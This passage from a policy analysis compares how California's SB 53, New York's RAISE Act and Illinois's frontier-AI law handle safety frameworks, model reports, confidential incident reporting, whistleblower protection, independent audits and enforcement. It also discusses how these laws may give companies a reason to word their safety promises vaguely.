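A large developer's published framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which may be a stricter standard.

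The report that comes with a new model includes basic facts such as the company's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

These requirements are much less demanding than STREAM's. A company could meet them without stating how many times it ran a test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities or which result would have changed its conclusion. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare but won't supply the missing details.

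The laws are stronger on timing, because the report must appear no later than the model. A release without a model card, like xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, could now lead to a fine if the company and model are above the thresholds. The laws exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still try to avoid the deadline by calling a release experimental, though that argument would be weak for a product open to everyone.

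Companies can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This improves on the Seoul commitments, under which companies could omit information without saying so.

### What only officials see

State officials receive information about models that are not available to customers. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the regulator agrees.

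A model like Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" should therefore appear in these summaries if the company has assessed its risks, even if the public hasn't heard of it. California's bill would originally have made the internal risk assessments public, but amendments made them confidential.

Incident reports are confidential too. California must publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on them every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Readers may learn how many incidents a state reviewed, but raters won't be able to use that number to score a company.

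New York and Illinois may also learn of incidents sooner. Their 72-hour deadline starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, while California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers one. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In other cases the reports go to the state, and the laws don't require the company to tell the victim. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion would probably not have broken any of these laws.

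Officials can also get information from employees. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so the law may not protect employees in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October firings. Amendments also removed the protections for contractors.

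Groups that publish ratings can cover companies below the thresholds, examine training data or lobbying, and call a framework bad, none of which a state regulator can do under these laws. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to reject a weak framework or order a test. The office receives the company's own summary of its risk assessment, so officials may know more than the public about what a lab claims without knowing whether the claims are true.

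### A reason to write vaguely

California can fine large developers that fail to comply with their own safety frameworks. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also makes firm promises a greater financial risk.

Suppose one company promises to pause deployment if more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed, and another says it "may consider" pausing. If both find that 2% succeed and keep deploying, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so a lawyer would probably advise either company to use the second wording.

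There isn't much evidence yet that the law has had this effect. xAI changed "would" to "may" a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge about eight weeks after the law took effect, but gave other reasons for doing so.

Anthropic also keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This lets a company put its legal obligations in one document and its voluntary goals in another. The separation may not keep the voluntary policy outside the law, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also fits that definition.

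Defenders of the laws can point to several protections against vagueness. A company must address all ten topics. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken a promise quietly. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, so a lab with a vague framework could still break the law by overstating its safeguards elsewhere. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

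New York may be able to go further. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new office can make rules, which it might use to specify how much detail is enough.

The other defence is that a stricter law might not have passed. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the bill's supporters called it a critical first step. The point is fair, but it doesn't give a company's lawyers any reason to choose the firmer wording, and someone outside the company would still have to check whether the company kept its promises.

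### Audits required by law

According to CSIS, legislators added such a check to SB 53 in July 2025, a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but removed it before the final vote. Senator Scott Wiener's press release that month, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the bill's approach as "trust, but verify." Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. New York also dropped a similar requirement.

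Illinois kept an audit requirement, under which each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but it can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking.

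The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can make the redactions the law permits in their copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. The audit checks compliance, not whether the company's safety argument is sound, so a company with a vague framework would easily pass. An Illinois audit would not necessarily include a finding like METR's that Anthropic hadn't supported its "very low" risk rating.

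Even so, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that other laws may also move towards third-party verification.

California has approached the problem from the other side. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the terms:

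- **AB 1405** makes auditors register with the state from January 2029 if they check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with California law. They can't review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- **SB 813** creates a voluntary higher tier, called Independent Verification Organizations, whose credentials come from the government. An audit can also help a company reduce its legal liability for harm caused by AI.

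The rule on business interests could affect Accenture because of its partnership with Anthropic. Illinois bars only a "financial interest", and it is less clear whether that covers such a partnership.

Applicants for registration supply their contact details, any relevant certifications and a description of their services and procedures. Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent. The liability benefit might persuade companies to hire auditors voluntarily, but it also gives them a reason to look for lenient ones.

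Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some of their deadlines by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier labs, which would give embedded evaluators official backing.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not seem to have announced any fines under SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue, and much of the evidence of a violation would be inside the company, so the lack of fines isn't strong evidence that labs are complying. The main duties in New York and Illinois have not started.

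The European Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers. These requests can cover documents that raters can't demand, but they don't mean the Commission has found a violation.

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order created a framework for companies to give the government access to models before release, and CSIS lists five companies that have agreements with CAISI, the government's testing centre: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary and has no fine of its own for companies that ignore it.

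Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. The Trump administration wants a light national law that would override them, and in December 2025 it ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

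California is considering stricter rules. On 18 November it published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). If the state wrote standards, companies would have less incentive to draft vaguely, because they would no longer choose the wording of all their own obligations.
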